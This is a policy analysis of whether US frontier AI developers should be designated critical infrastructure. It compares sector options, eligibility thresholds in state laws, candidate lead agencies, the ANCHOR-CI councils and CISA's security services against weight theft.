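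Other senior officials spoke about AI in September, but they discussed regulation and liability rather than designation. On 29 September the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said the administration wanted to avoid a "top-down regulatory regime", according to MeriTalk's *Cairncross*. His position does not rule out designation, which need not impose any rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that AI companies should not get exemptions from liability and warned against letting large labs capture their regulators. He would presumably be wary of a designation that seemed to favour them.

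The White House has been working on AI through its own task force. CISA was absent from public discussions of the task force, and experts said in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators as a result. CISA's absence is awkward for ARI, which wants the agency to lead its proposed AI sector.

### Three routes compared

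The government could create an AI sector, make AI a subsector of Information Technology, or treat individual AI developers as members of existing sectors and prioritize the most important developers.

| Route | Who would decide | What developers would gain | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI sector | The President | Their own lead agency and councils | Overlap with information technology, energy and manufacturing |
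| Subsector of Information Technology | The President or the Secretary of Homeland Security | A specialist group within a sector that CISA already leads | Power supply and much of the chip industry stay outside |
| Individual companies in existing sectors | CISA and the sector agencies | Priority for federal help | No common forum for AI developers |

A new sector makes the most sense if ARI is right that chips, data centres, power and models need one plan. It would also attract the most attention from agencies and Congress, which could affect how they allocate funding. But it would lead to a long argument over the sector's boundaries, and companies that make chips or generate electricity could end up with two lead agencies.

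A subsector would be simpler and has a precedent in election infrastructure, which the Department of Homeland Security placed within the government facilities sector in 2017. It would give ARI the lead agency it wants, because CISA already leads on information technology. Developers could have their own council and information sharing centre, and the government would not have to claim that AI is as distinct from software as the water and energy sectors are from each other. If the aim is coordination, a subsector looks like the best of the three routes for frontier developers.

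Listing individual companies fits Andersen's approach best. CISA could list a few developers as systemically important entities under NSM-22 without including thousands of smaller AI firms. But the list is based on how much harm disrupting a company would cause. A developer with few customers and an extremely dangerous model might not qualify, even though its weights would be among those a foreign state most wanted to steal.

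## Which companies would qualify

ARI's proposed AI sector would include organisations whose primary purpose is to develop or run AI. That definition covers many small firms and arguably excludes Google, whose main business is advertising. An imprecise definition does little harm as long as members only attend meetings and receive threat reports. If membership brought security rules or priority for federal help, officials would need a test for who belongs, and the choice of test would change which companies qualified.

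### What officials could measure

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. Legislators like it because it is a single number that a developer can estimate before training starts. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations, which began as a rough proxy. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used it to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) that no research has found models above that threshold especially likely to cause a catastrophe.

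A training-compute threshold misses small models that perform well. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but OpenAI almost certainly trained it with fewer than 10^26 operations. Models of this kind also do better with more computing time per question, which training compute does not include. As computing gets cheaper, companies well behind the frontier will eventually cross a fixed threshold too.

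Revenue is easier to check because companies already keep accounts. It indicates fairly well whether a company can pay for a serious security department, but it doesn't reliably show whether the company has anything dangerous to protect. For example, a laboratory may have a very good model and billions from investors but no revenue, because it sells nothing.

Officials could also measure what a model can do, such as how often it breaks into a realistic computer network without help. This approach comes closest to what governments worry about, and it would cover a small model with a dangerous skill. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that it would work as a legal trigger. Experts disagree about which abilities matter and how to measure them, and a dangerous ability may emerge during training, when it is hardest to assess. Developers would also have a reason not to look for such abilities if finding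 one brought legal duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan would still consider a cautiously written trigger for models that clearly show highly dangerous abilities.

Dependence is the test closest to the statutory definition of critical infrastructure. Under this test, the kind of customer matters more than the number, because an outage that stops one ambulance service from dispatching its crews is more serious than one that leaves a million students without a study aid. Dependence can be hard to trace, since a hospital may buy scheduling software from a vendor that rents a model through a cloud company. The hospital may not know whose model it relies on, and the developer may not know that the hospital uses it. Officials would have to ask customers in each sector, and ask again when vendors changed suppliers.

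The last possible test is whether a developer holds weights worth stealing. A spy gains little from stealing a model if anyone can download one that is nearly as good. The weights also become less valuable within months as new models appear, so a list based on this test would quickly go out of date. Intelligence agencies are best placed to judge because they know what foreign states are looking for, but they seldom explain their reasoning to the companies concerned. However, this is the only one of the five tests that would reliably pick out a developer with a very capable model that it has never sold to anyone.

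### Testing the model or testing the company

Compute and capability are properties of a model, while revenue is a property of a company. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that frontier AI law should mostly use tests that apply to the company rather than the model. They compare American drug regulation, which applies to individual products, with bank regulation, which applies largely to institutions. They think AI developers are more like banks, whose products can become risky overnight because of a problem elsewhere in the bank, than like drug makers, whose products change little after leaving the factory.

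Part of their case is that training compute is hard to measure. When compute thresholds first appeared, developers spent about 99 per cent of training compute on the initial stage, in which a model learns to predict text. By 2025 industry observers put later stages at 10 to 20 per cent and expected the share to grow. Regulators then have to decide which computing counts toward the threshold. Many developers train models on text that other models have written, and the computing needed to produce that text might or might not belong in the total. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved point, so some of the work is repeated. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, training becomes hard to separate from ordinary use. Regulators could settle these questions, but two states could settle them differently, so that a model was covered in only one of them. Developers would also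 have a reason to choose whichever method of counting kept them under the threshold, and regulators would have a reason to audit them.

A model test also misses risks that don't come from any particular model. For example, a developer might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign state steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its internal systems.

As an illustration, the paper suggests covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. This threshold would exempt start-ups, and it would need updating less often than a compute threshold because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. It would also cover laboratories that invest heavily but have no sales, which a revenue test would miss.

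A company could try to stay under the spending threshold by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways of treating linked companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with perhaps five to ten American firms at the frontier. They admit they have no very good answer to another objection, that a test based on spending would miss many of the companies that mattered if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier.

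The argument for regulating companies rather than models also applies quite well to critical infrastructure status, since an agency gives security clearances to employees and threat briefings to companies, not to models. Developers also want the government's help against threats such as the theft of methods and the planting of insiders. However, a spending test cannot rank the companies it covers. Two developers that each spend $3 billion may differ enormously in how many hospitals rely on them, or in how much a foreign intelligence service would like a copy of their best model.

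### The thresholds in state law

California, New York and Illinois have each combined a model test with a company test. California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. This answers one question about later training stages, but the definition does not mention failed runs or text written by other models.

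A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun training such a model and has used, or intends to use, that much computing. A start-up that downloads and adapts someone else's large model appears to fall outside the law because it did not do most of the computing itself. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates include parent companies, subsidiaries and companies under common control, which preempts the evasion that Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss.

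Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model and report serious safety incidents. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. The original act applied to companies that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million on computing in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed the amendment replacing this test on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* recounts, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated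 at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with a law that also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies annual independent audits of large developers as the main difference from the other two states' laws. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same compute and revenue thresholds, and the Daily Herald also reported the $500 million figure.

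The revenue figure is a political choice. An earlier version of SB 53 set it at $100 million to avoid burdening smaller start-ups, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Developers can predict their own compute use, but outsiders struggle to verify it because developers rarely publish the figure. The legislature also conceded in its findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need separate legislation.

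A federal designation could use these thresholds. Companies have already had to determine whether they meet them, and three states agree on them, which is rare and worth preserving. A new definition would be an unwelcome third, after the state thresholds and the "covered frontier models" of the June 2026 executive order. But the state laws address the harm a model might do to other people. Critical infrastructure status depends on the harm to the country if the model became unavailable, and the case for help with security depends largely on the harm if someone stole it. A company can matter for one of these reasons but not the others.

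### From sectors to a list of companies

The government can name the few companies that matter most instead of defining a whole industry. The 2007 law that created the classified list of critical assets was an early attempt at this, and it proved hard to carry out. The Congressional Research Service describes an even earlier inventory in which San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset while New York City entered its subway stations one by one. After 2009, officials judged nominations for the classified list by four consequences: deaths, economic loss, the length of a mass evacuation, and effects on national security. Some states stopped taking part because of the cost or because they could not model what a failure would do. In 2022, CISA itself and others told government auditors that the results were of little use.

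The San Francisco problem would arise again with an AI developer, which could be counted as one company, a dozen data centres or a single file of weights. Theft of the weights would score nothing on evacuation and would probably score only on national security.

Section 9 of President Obama's Executive Order 13636, *Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (February 2013), required the Secretary of Homeland Security to identify, within 150 days, infrastructure where a cyber incident "could reasonably result in catastrophic regional or national effects" on public health or safety, the economy or national security. The secretary had to apply consistent, objective criteria and update the list every year. The secretary would confidentially tell companies that they were on the list and why, and they could ask the department to reconsider.

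Being on the list brought modest benefits. The department would prioritise security clearances for infrastructure staff at listed companies. Agencies would report to the president each year on listed companies' participation in a voluntary security programme, and regulators had to consider the list when judging whether their existing rules were adequate. The section put no security duties on the companies.

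It also made an exception, under which the secretary "shall not identify any commercial information technology products or consumer information technology services". A chatbot that the public uses by subscription looks very much like a consumer information technology service, and a model that businesses rent looks like a commercial product. A broad reading of the exception would therefore keep frontier developers off the list altogether. But if the exception protects only the products and services themselves, the department could still list a training cluster or the systems that store the weights. This narrower reading fits the words, though a company that did not want to be listed would argue for the broad one.

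### The Solarium bargain

Congress's original Cyberspace Solarium Commission wanted a list with more consequences. Its category, "systemically important critical infrastructure", covered targets whose loss would disrupt the economy, public health or national security. Under what the commission called a bargain, owners would have to meet security baselines and report cyber incidents to CISA. In return, they might get protection against some lawsuits or priority for federal aid after an attack, according to PubKGroup's *Carrots and Sticks Proposed for "Systemically Important Critical Infrastructure"*.

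Congress could not agree on the terms. Representative John Katko, the senior Republican on the House Homeland Security Committee, wanted reporting to be voluntary, while Democrats Jim Langevin and Yvette Clarke, also on the committee, wanted it to be mandatory, according to PubKGroup's *Critical Infrastructure Designation for Major Cloud Service Providers*. Katko introduced a bill in 2021 that did not pass. In 2022 Langevin got a version into the House's annual defence bill, but the final act left it out.

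Opposition from affected industries was probably one reason. Owners would certainly face new duties but would benefit only if somebody attacked or sued them. Another reason may be that Congress had already achieved one of the bargain's aims in March 2022, when it passed CIRCIA and made incident reporting compulsory.

The negotiations also reopened the 2013 exception. Lawmakers discussed whether to include Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, because so much else had come to run on them. People now make the same argument about frontier models, though it is better documented for cloud computing. If the exception no longer made sense for the cloud companies by 2021, it would be hard to defend for a model provider that banks and hospitals came to depend on in the same way.

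### Systemically important entities

CISA set up an office in March 2023 to start on a list without waiting for legislation, according to American Banker's *Biden orders spy agencies to share more cyber-threat intel with banks*, and NSM-22 gave the work a presidential mandate 13 months later. The law firm alert *New White House Policy Previews Increased Cybersecurity Oversight and Regulation* traces the mandate to both the Solarium commission's recommendation and the 2013 order. The NSM-22 list is of organisations rather than assets, which avoids the problem of how to count a system such as a subway. The definition covers any organisation that owns, operates or otherwise controls the infrastructure. A developer that rents its computing could therefore qualify without owning a data centre, if officials accepted that its model or service was critical infrastructure.

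NSM-22 carried over the commission's list but not its liability protection or new statutory duties, which only Congress could create. Being on the list may still affect regulation, because the memorandum instructs regulators to consider it when they write risk management requirements, according to Crowell's *Changes to Critical Infrastructure Requirements*. Banking trade groups supported how the administration planned to use the designation.

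The memorandum left the method for choosing companies to CISA and other agencies. CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* confirms that the agency has begun the work, but the government does not publish the list, so outsiders can't tell whether any AI developer is on it. Google or Microsoft could well be, because of their cloud businesses. It is also unclear whether the 2013 exception for information technology still applies. The definition in NSM-22 does not repeat it, but the law firm Freshfields notes that the new list also satisfies an existing requirement for the Department of Homeland Security to list critical infrastructure. If officials use one list for both purposes, they have to decide whether to apply the old exception.

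Keeping the list of qualifying companies secret would make it harder for an enemy to choose targets. Secrecy would protect AI companies less than it usually does companies in other sectors, because anyone can guess their names. It would also keep the public from seeing whether the government was favouring particular companies.

### CISA's turn towards the most wanted assets

The "crown jewels" approach that Andersen set out for CISA in 2026 relies even less on sectors. CISA would consider how likely adversaries are to attack a system and how much damage its compromise would do. According to GovCIO Media, he said this would give the agency an attack surface it could manage "in a realistic and reasonable way". Possible examples included power grid connections, communications networks, transport systems and health care databases.

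The two halves of that approach can give different answers for AI. A list of likely targets would include frontier model weights, which must be among the things that foreign intelligence services most want from any American company. It is harder to say whether their compromise would do the most damage, because the harm comes later and elsewhere. The health care databases are a precedent. A hospital suffers if its database goes down, but thieves also copy such databases, which harms patients even though the system keeps working. If CISA counts that as a serious compromise, it has no reason in principle to leave out stolen weights.

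Andersen has called data centres, but not AI itself, probably critical. A developer's training site might therefore qualify while the model inside it did not. That would be odd, because the building is easier to replace than the model.

### Seven developers and three tests

The table applies some of these tests to actual companies, and the results differ widely. "Compute and revenue" means the threshold for a large frontier developer in the three state laws, with 2025 as the revenue year. "Dependence" means that suddenly losing the developer's service would badly disrupt essential services in the United States. "Weight theft" means that a foreign state would gain a lot from a secret copy of the developer's best model.

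| Developer | Compute and revenue | Dependence | Weight theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes: revenue in the billions | Plausible, not proven | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes: revenue in the billions | Plausible, not proven | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes: parent's revenue above $100 billion | Plausible, not proven | Yes |
| Meta | Very probably: revenue above $100 billion | Weak | Only for models it has not published |
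| xAI | Yes, with SpaceX as an affiliate | Weak | Probably |
| Mistral | Probably not: revenue below $500 million | Weak in the US, stronger in France | Doubtful |
| Small open-weight developer | No | Possible, but copies keep working | No, after release |

The entries in the first column are the most certain, although they too involve some guesswork. Revenue is easy to establish. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and Elon Musk controls both xAI and SpaceX, so the affiliate rule would bring in xAI even if it sold nothing itself. The five large American developers do not generally disclose their compute, so it is inferred from the size of their training programmes. Mistral, the French developer, is the borderline case. When the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, the previous calendar year's revenue will be that of 2026, and a fast-growing company can go from exempt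 to covered without any change in its models.

Selecting companies by how much essential services depend on them gives a shorter and much less certain list. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell models widely to businesses and government departments, but that does not prove that losing any one of them would stop essential services. Meta drops off the list because many organisations that use its downloadable models run them on their own machines and would carry on if Meta went offline. A French official might reasonably list Mistral while an American official would ignore it, since each is concerned with their own country's services.

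OpenAI, Anthropic and Google most clearly qualify under the weight-theft test. Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws make the model as attractive to spies as to customers. xAI probably belongs with them, even though few essential services rely on it. Mistral is doubtful because a thief could get models of similar quality for free. A start-up with an exceptional unreleased model but no customers or revenue would pass this test and fail the other two, and it is likely to have the weakest security of all these companies.

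The three most obvious candidates do well on all the tests, so a short list would probably include them whatever its criteria. The choice of test affects whether Meta, xAI, Mistral and the start-up qualify. If the purpose is to protect model weights, the state thresholds would be a reasonable first filter, provided officials could add a smaller developer when the intelligence agencies thought its model was worth stealing. NSM-22's list, which ranks organisations by the harm that disrupting them would cause, doesn't offer a clear way to add such a developer.

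### Developers that publish their weights

Some developers let anyone download their models' weights. A theft test no longer applies to those models because the weights are no longer secret. The state laws reflect this by requiring large developers to explain how they secure *unreleased* weights.

Users of an open-weight model have their own copies, so they can keep working if its developer fails. They may still rely on the developer for corrections, and they rely on whoever hosts the files. An attacker who replaced a popular model's files with a tampered version could reach thousands of organisations. To prevent this, users need ways to check that a download is genuine, and the hosting site needs good security. It may therefore make more sense to put the host on a priority list than the developer.

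A developer that publishes its models still needs to protect its work before release. Its training methods may be secret, its unfinished models certainly are, and a leak could put a model into circulation before anyone has tested it for dangerous abilities. A developer that publishes some models and keeps others private, as Meta and Mistral do, would need protection for only part of its work. A company-wide test handles this badly because it treats public and secret models alike.

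Designation could also have the perverse effect of encouraging developers to publish their model weights. If it imposed expensive security duties on companies that keep their weights secret, a developer could avoid some of those duties by publishing. The leading companies are unlikely to give away their main product to avoid compliance costs, but a second-tier developer, which earns less from secrecy, might.

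An open-weight model with dangerous abilities would pass a capability test, but the usual benefits of designation would not reduce the danger. CISA can help a company keep intruders out, but it has no way to recall a model that people have already downloaded. If such models become common, Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend investing heavily in making existing critical infrastructure harder to attack. Water companies and hospitals, which already belong to critical infrastructure sectors, would then need the government's help most.

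## Which agency would lead, and how well lead agencies perform

If the government treated an AI developer as critical infrastructure, the developer would deal mainly with one federal agency. That agency would be CISA if the developer belonged to the Information Technology sector. If the President created a separate sector for AI, he would have to choose a lead agency, and several departments might want the role.

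### What a lead agency must do

Section 665d of title 6 of the U.S. Code gives every sector risk management agency six duties:

- support risk management, by helping owners find and fix weaknesses and by recommending security measures;
- assess the sector's physical and cyber risks and rank them;
- coordinate, by acting as the sector's everyday federal contact and chairing its council of government bodies;
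- help companies and the government share information about threats;
- support the response to an incident and the recovery from it;
- contribute to emergency plans and exercises.

These duties fit AI developers better than the definition of critical infrastructure does. The lead agency recommends measures against the consequences of "destruction, compromise, and disruption", and the theft of a developer's model weights is a compromise. The agency must also work with the Director of National Intelligence to identify the intelligence that infrastructure owners need. A developer could ask which foreign intelligence services were trying to steal its weights, and the agency would have to pass the question on, though the law does not guarantee an answer.

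Lead-agency status lets an agency recommend security measures but not order them. The law on lead agencies directs each one to use the authorities it has under other laws, and adds no power to write rules, inspect sites or fine companies. The Transportation Security Administration could give orders to pipeline operators after the Colonial Pipeline attack only because Congress had separately given it that power. No federal agency has clear power like this over how a frontier developer guards its model weights, so naming a lead agency would not produce binding security rules.

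The law also requires lead agencies to coordinate most of this work with CISA's director. CISA would therefore help protect AI developers even if another department led.

### The 2024 review of AI risk assessments

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave lead agencies 90 days to assess the risks that AI posed to their sectors. Nine agencies submitted 17 assessments, one for each sector and one for election infrastructure. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the assessments with six steps it considered essential to a risk assessment. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that none of the 17 fully covered all six.

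The agencies' assessments were strong on description but weak on measuring risk. All 17 identified uses of AI in the sector, 15 fully documented their methods, and 16 included ways to reduce risk. But only one gave the likelihood that a threat would succeed, and none fully evaluated the level of risk, which requires estimating both likelihood and harm. This made it hard to match remedies to risks, which seven assessments did in part and ten not at all. One assessment, for example, listed remedies for attacks that use AI but did not connect them to specific risks.

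The agencies blamed the short deadline, the pace of change in AI and a lack of data. Those are reasonable excuses for a first attempt, but GAO also criticized the guidance from the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. Most agencies had followed its template, which did not cover likelihood. CISA issued a better template in August 2024, but it still did not fully cover likelihood.

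GAO recommended that the department quickly fix the guidance and share it with every lead agency. The department agreed and expected to finish by 31 March 2025. In February 2026 the recommendation was still open, and the expected completion date had slipped two years, to 31 March 2027. The department told GAO that the infrastructure review Trump had ordered in March 2025 had paused implementation of NSM-22. It did not expect final guidance until June 2026, and agencies would then need more time to act on it. NSM-22 may still be in force, but agencies were not carrying it out for at least part of that time. Trump had also revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, days before the second round of assessments was due.

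GAO's review is limited evidence of how well lead agencies would protect AI developers. It covered one hurried exercise about the use of AI in places such as utilities and hospitals, not the security of the companies that train models. GAO also did not identify which agency wrote each assessment, so the results do not help in choosing between agencies such as Energy and Homeland Security. Commerce took no part in the exercise because it does not lead a sector.

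Still, the likelihood of model weight theft would be at least as hard to estimate as that of the risks in those assessments, because such theft seldom becomes public. A lead agency for AI would need intelligence reports to make even a rough estimate.

In August 2024, GAO also reported that the Environmental Protection Agency, which leads on water, urgently needed a strategy for cyber risks to water systems. The U.S. Code requires GAO to report every four years on how effectively lead agencies carry out their duties, and the next report is due by 1 January 2027.

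### CISA's capacity

CISA leads eight of the 16 sectors and coordinates work across all of them. Its workforce fell from roughly 3,400 employees to about 2,400 during 2025. The President's fiscal 2026 budget request proposed cutting nearly $500 million from the agency's budget of about $3 billion.

Trouble at the Department of Homeland Security has also slowed CISA's work. A department shutdown in early 2026 forced CISA to postpone public meetings on its incident reporting rule until June, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *CISA Publishes CIRCIA Meeting Schedule* (2026). Smart Cities Dive reported that turmoil in the department's leadership delayed approval of ANCHOR-CI the same year.

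CISA could probably take on the frontier AI developers even at its present size, because there are only a handful and they already talk to the government. Expertise may be a bigger problem than staff numbers, because a developer trying to stop a foreign state from copying its model weights needs advice from people who know how training clusters work.

### From CIPAC to ANCHOR-CI

Lead agencies do much of their work through councils of infrastructure owners and government officials. From 2006 these councils met under the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which exempted them from the federal law on open meetings.

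Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, abolished CIPAC in March 2025, and the government had no formal replacement for more than a year. Industry representatives said their sectors had stopped discussing some sensitive subjects with officials. The oil and gas industry stopped sharing the findings of its cyber working group until the department restored legal protections, according to *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research institute in Washington.

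ANCHOR-CI, which the department established on 1 July 2026, has four types of council:

- sector councils, which continue the old pairs of industry and government councils;
- cross-sector councils, for problems that affect several sectors at once;
- industry councils, for industries that span more than one sector;
- regional councils, for infrastructure owners in the same area.

The Secretary exempted ANCHOR-CI from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the open-meetings law, so its councils can meet in private. ANCHOR-CI will run for two years, and the Secretary can renew it for two-year terms without limit.

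Industries chose their own representatives under CIPAC, whereas under ANCHOR-CI lead agencies may recommend members, but CISA's director approves them and can appoint others. FDD sees some advantage in the change, since CISA could assemble the right companies quickly during an emergency without waiting for an industry to agree. The old method had also produced uneven councils. In 2022 CISA's advisers noted "variation in the collective capability of each sector to support national risk efforts".

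Bob Kolasky, who ran CISA's National Risk Management Center, is more wary. In CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*, he called for consistent procedures so that membership would not depend on being in favour with an agency or administration. Such favouritism would be a particular danger for frontier AI, because a council without OpenAI or Anthropic would miss a large part of the industry it was supposed to protect, whereas leaving one bank off a banking council makes little difference.

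The notice that set up ANCHOR-CI omits many of the rules in CIPAC's charter, such as those on meetings, ethics and record keeping. Kelly Rae Murray, who led CISA's chemical security office, writes in HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* that she expects later bylaws to include them. Until then, a company cannot know exactly what it is joining. Smart Cities Dive also reported that the new framework lacks CIPAC's liability protections, which companies had relied on when they shared information.

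### A council for AI developers

ANCHOR-CI could give AI developers a council without creating a new sector. Industry councils are meant for companies that support several sectors but don't fit naturally into any of them. Murray lists cloud providers, data centre operators and advanced technology firms among these companies. According to Hayden, the former homeland security official, CISA's director can also add individual companies to existing sectors.

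No AI council under ANCHOR-CI is publicly known. Johnson interviewed Hayden and Kolasky in August about ANCHOR-CI and the AI industry, and neither mentioned one. The interviews took place only seven weeks after the framework began, so they are weak evidence of what CISA has done since.

Andersen could presumably approve such a council without deciding whether AI itself counts as infrastructure. Its members could meet privately with officials and each other, but the council would not add AI to NSM-22's list of sectors or give the industry a lead agency with a legal duty to assess its risks.

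### The candidates compared

The table compares the main candidates to lead an AI sector. The entries are rough judgments from what each agency already does.

| Candidate | Legal authority | Technical skill | Classified access | Industry trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Leads eight sectors, few powers to compel | Good on networks, thin on frontier models | Good, but relies on intelligence agencies | Damaged in 2025 |
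| Commerce, with its AI centre | Leads no sector, controls exports | Good on testing models | Limited | Probably good among developers |
| Energy | Leads the energy sector | Good on supercomputing and power | Strong, through nuclear weapons work | Good among utilities |
| National Security Agency | Leads no sector | Best on foreign state hackers | Strongest | Doubtful, especially abroad |
| Shared leadership | Depends on who shares | Potentially the best | Strong if the NSA takes part | Depends on who companies deal with |

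ARI's report calls for an "AI-specific" lead agency without naming one, but co-author Jessica Maksimov argued for CISA in an interview with Johnson. She cited its statutory mission, its experience with eight sectors and its work on cyber problems that cross industries. She also wanted an agency that could coordinate every other department, because AI will be used in finance, energy and government services at once. CISA is the only candidate that already has this coordinating role.

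Her argument is strongest on outages. If a model failed and took hospital and banking software down with it, someone would have to coordinate across several sectors, which CISA already does. The argument is weaker on theft, because stopping a foreign intelligence service from copying weights takes knowledge of that service and of AI systems, and other parts of the government have more of both. CISA's acting director also doubts that AI is infrastructure, which is a disadvantage for an agency that would have to argue for the sector's interests.

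Commerce's main asset is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that evaluates frontier models. Its staff know the models and the people who build them. But testing whether a model can write an attack is a different job from keeping intruders out of the company that made it. Commerce also enforces export controls, and a developer might hesitate to report a security failure to a department that could penalise it for where its technology ended up.

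The Department of Energy has guarded nuclear weapons secrets for decades, and its laboratories run some of the world's largest supercomputers. This work requires protections close to those in RAND's upper security levels, such as isolated networks, vetted staff and protected buildings. The department is also the lead agency for the energy sector, so it could help with a data centre's power supply. It is less suited to coordinating with the rest of the economy, since a hospital that relied on a failed model, for example, would have no reason to contact it.

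The National Security Agency (NSA) knows most about the attackers. Its Artificial Intelligence Security Center, CISA, the FBI and allied agencies jointly published guidance on protecting AI data in May 2025. But the NSA is a spy agency inside the Defense Department, and a developer that sells to European banks would not want customers to think the NSA supervised its systems. The agency would do better as a source of threat reports and technical advice than as the developers' main contact.

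Several agencies could also share the lead role. Some sectors already have two lead agencies, and ARI proposes dividing the work. It wants CISA and NIST to classify AI systems by how advanced they are, where they are used and what harm they could do. CISA and CAISI would then set baseline security guidance for AI data centres. If the NSA added intelligence about attackers, this arrangement would cover both outages and theft better than any single agency could. The agencies would need a written division of duties, or a developer that found an intruder might not know which of them would act.

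### Who would decide

Hayden expects a turf war over AI security, similar to the one over space. He told Johnson that earlier efforts to make space a sector had been "as complicated as trying to find an owner", because everyone in government had to agree on which agency came first. Agreement could be even harder to reach on AI, because the departments of Commerce and the Treasury have become more prominent in AI policy under Trump, and neither has an obvious reason to give way to a smaller agency inside Homeland Security.

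Kolasky thinks CISA is well placed to lead, and he expects OpenAI, Anthropic and data centre operators to become critical infrastructure eventually. But he warned Johnson against adding an AI sector and telling it to work like the other 16, which are "all over the place in terms of how they're functioning". A developer might get little more than a mailing list in a neglected sector, whereas an active one would give it regular contact with officials who knew its business.

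The White House task force on superintelligence, in place since October 2026, stands above the departments, so it could settle the dispute over which agency should lead by naming one and telling the others what to contribute. The task force is a poor candidate to lead the sector itself because Section 665d assigns that role to a designated agency, the lead needs permanent staff to answer companies' calls and run exercises, and a later president could dissolve the task force.

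Keeping AI within the Information Technology sector would avoid much of the argument over which agency should lead. CAISI and the NSA could support CISA under an interagency agreement, without a new designation. CISA would still need to hire some people who understand frontier models, and Congress would have to keep funding those positions.

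## Government security help for infrastructure owners

A frontier AI developer can already get much of the security help that the US government offers critical infrastructure owners. Some of it is open to any private organisation, and a developer can probably get much of the rest through the information technology sector. Designation might give a developer higher priority, but a rich company can buy close equivalents of most of these services.

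The value of each service depends on the attacker. A criminal group usually wants a ransom and will often pick an easier target if the first one is well defended. A foreign state that wants a model's weights can spend years targeting one company and would prefer to go undetected.

### CISA's free services

CISA's vulnerability scanning service continuously checks a company's public internet addresses for weaknesses. CISA sends a weekly report, with extra alerts for urgent problems, and can also test public web applications. According to its *Cyber Hygiene Services* page, these services are free to American governments and to public and private infrastructure organisations, and usually start within three business days of signing up. Designation would make little difference to access, because CISA's *Assessments Service Request Form* offers the services to private organisations as well as to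 critical infrastructure. Applicants use the form to name the sector they "most closely" align with.

CISA claims that organisations typically reduce their risk and exposure by 40 per cent in the first year of scanning. A small water company might well see that improvement, but a frontier developer would probably gain less because it already has people who do this work. Scanning helps somewhat against criminals, who look for the same openings, but it does little against a state that has bribed an employee or found a flaw nobody else knows about, because it checks only what faces the internet.

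CISA also assesses how well organisations manage their security, including the risks of depending on outside suppliers. CISA's *Cyber Resource Hub* says these assessments are free and voluntary, and can help any organisation. A developer could buy a more thorough review from a private firm, and would need one if it was worried about attacks by a state.

The U.S. Code's *National Cyber Exercise Program* section requires CISA to prepare model exercises that private companies can adapt, and to help companies run and evaluate their own. It does not limit this help to designated sectors. However, the exercises must, where practicable, simulate the partial or complete incapacitation of a government or infrastructure network. This suits a ransomware attack, but a developer that wanted to rehearse the covert theft of its model weights would have to rewrite the scenario.

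Protective security advisers are CISA field staff who visit sites and advise owners on physical security. They could help a developer find weak points at a data centre's gates or loading bays that burglars and some spies could exploit. They would be less help against a spy who worked there and had a badge. Advisers visit at CISA's discretion, so designation could affect how soon one came.

After a cyber intrusion, a company can ask CISA for an incident response team. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, these teams help "non-Federal entities" find unauthorised activity, limit the damage and restore services. Companies outside designated sectors can ask too, but no company has a right to the help. The CISA director has "sole and unreviewable discretion" over each request, and helping one company creates no duty to help another.

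Commercial firms also respond to break-ins, and a rich developer can keep one on contract, which may be all it needs against a criminal group. CISA could offer more help if a state was responsible, because intelligence agencies may have seen the same intruders elsewhere. Designation might give a developer priority if several companies needed a CISA team at once.

### Does designation open federal monitoring programmes?

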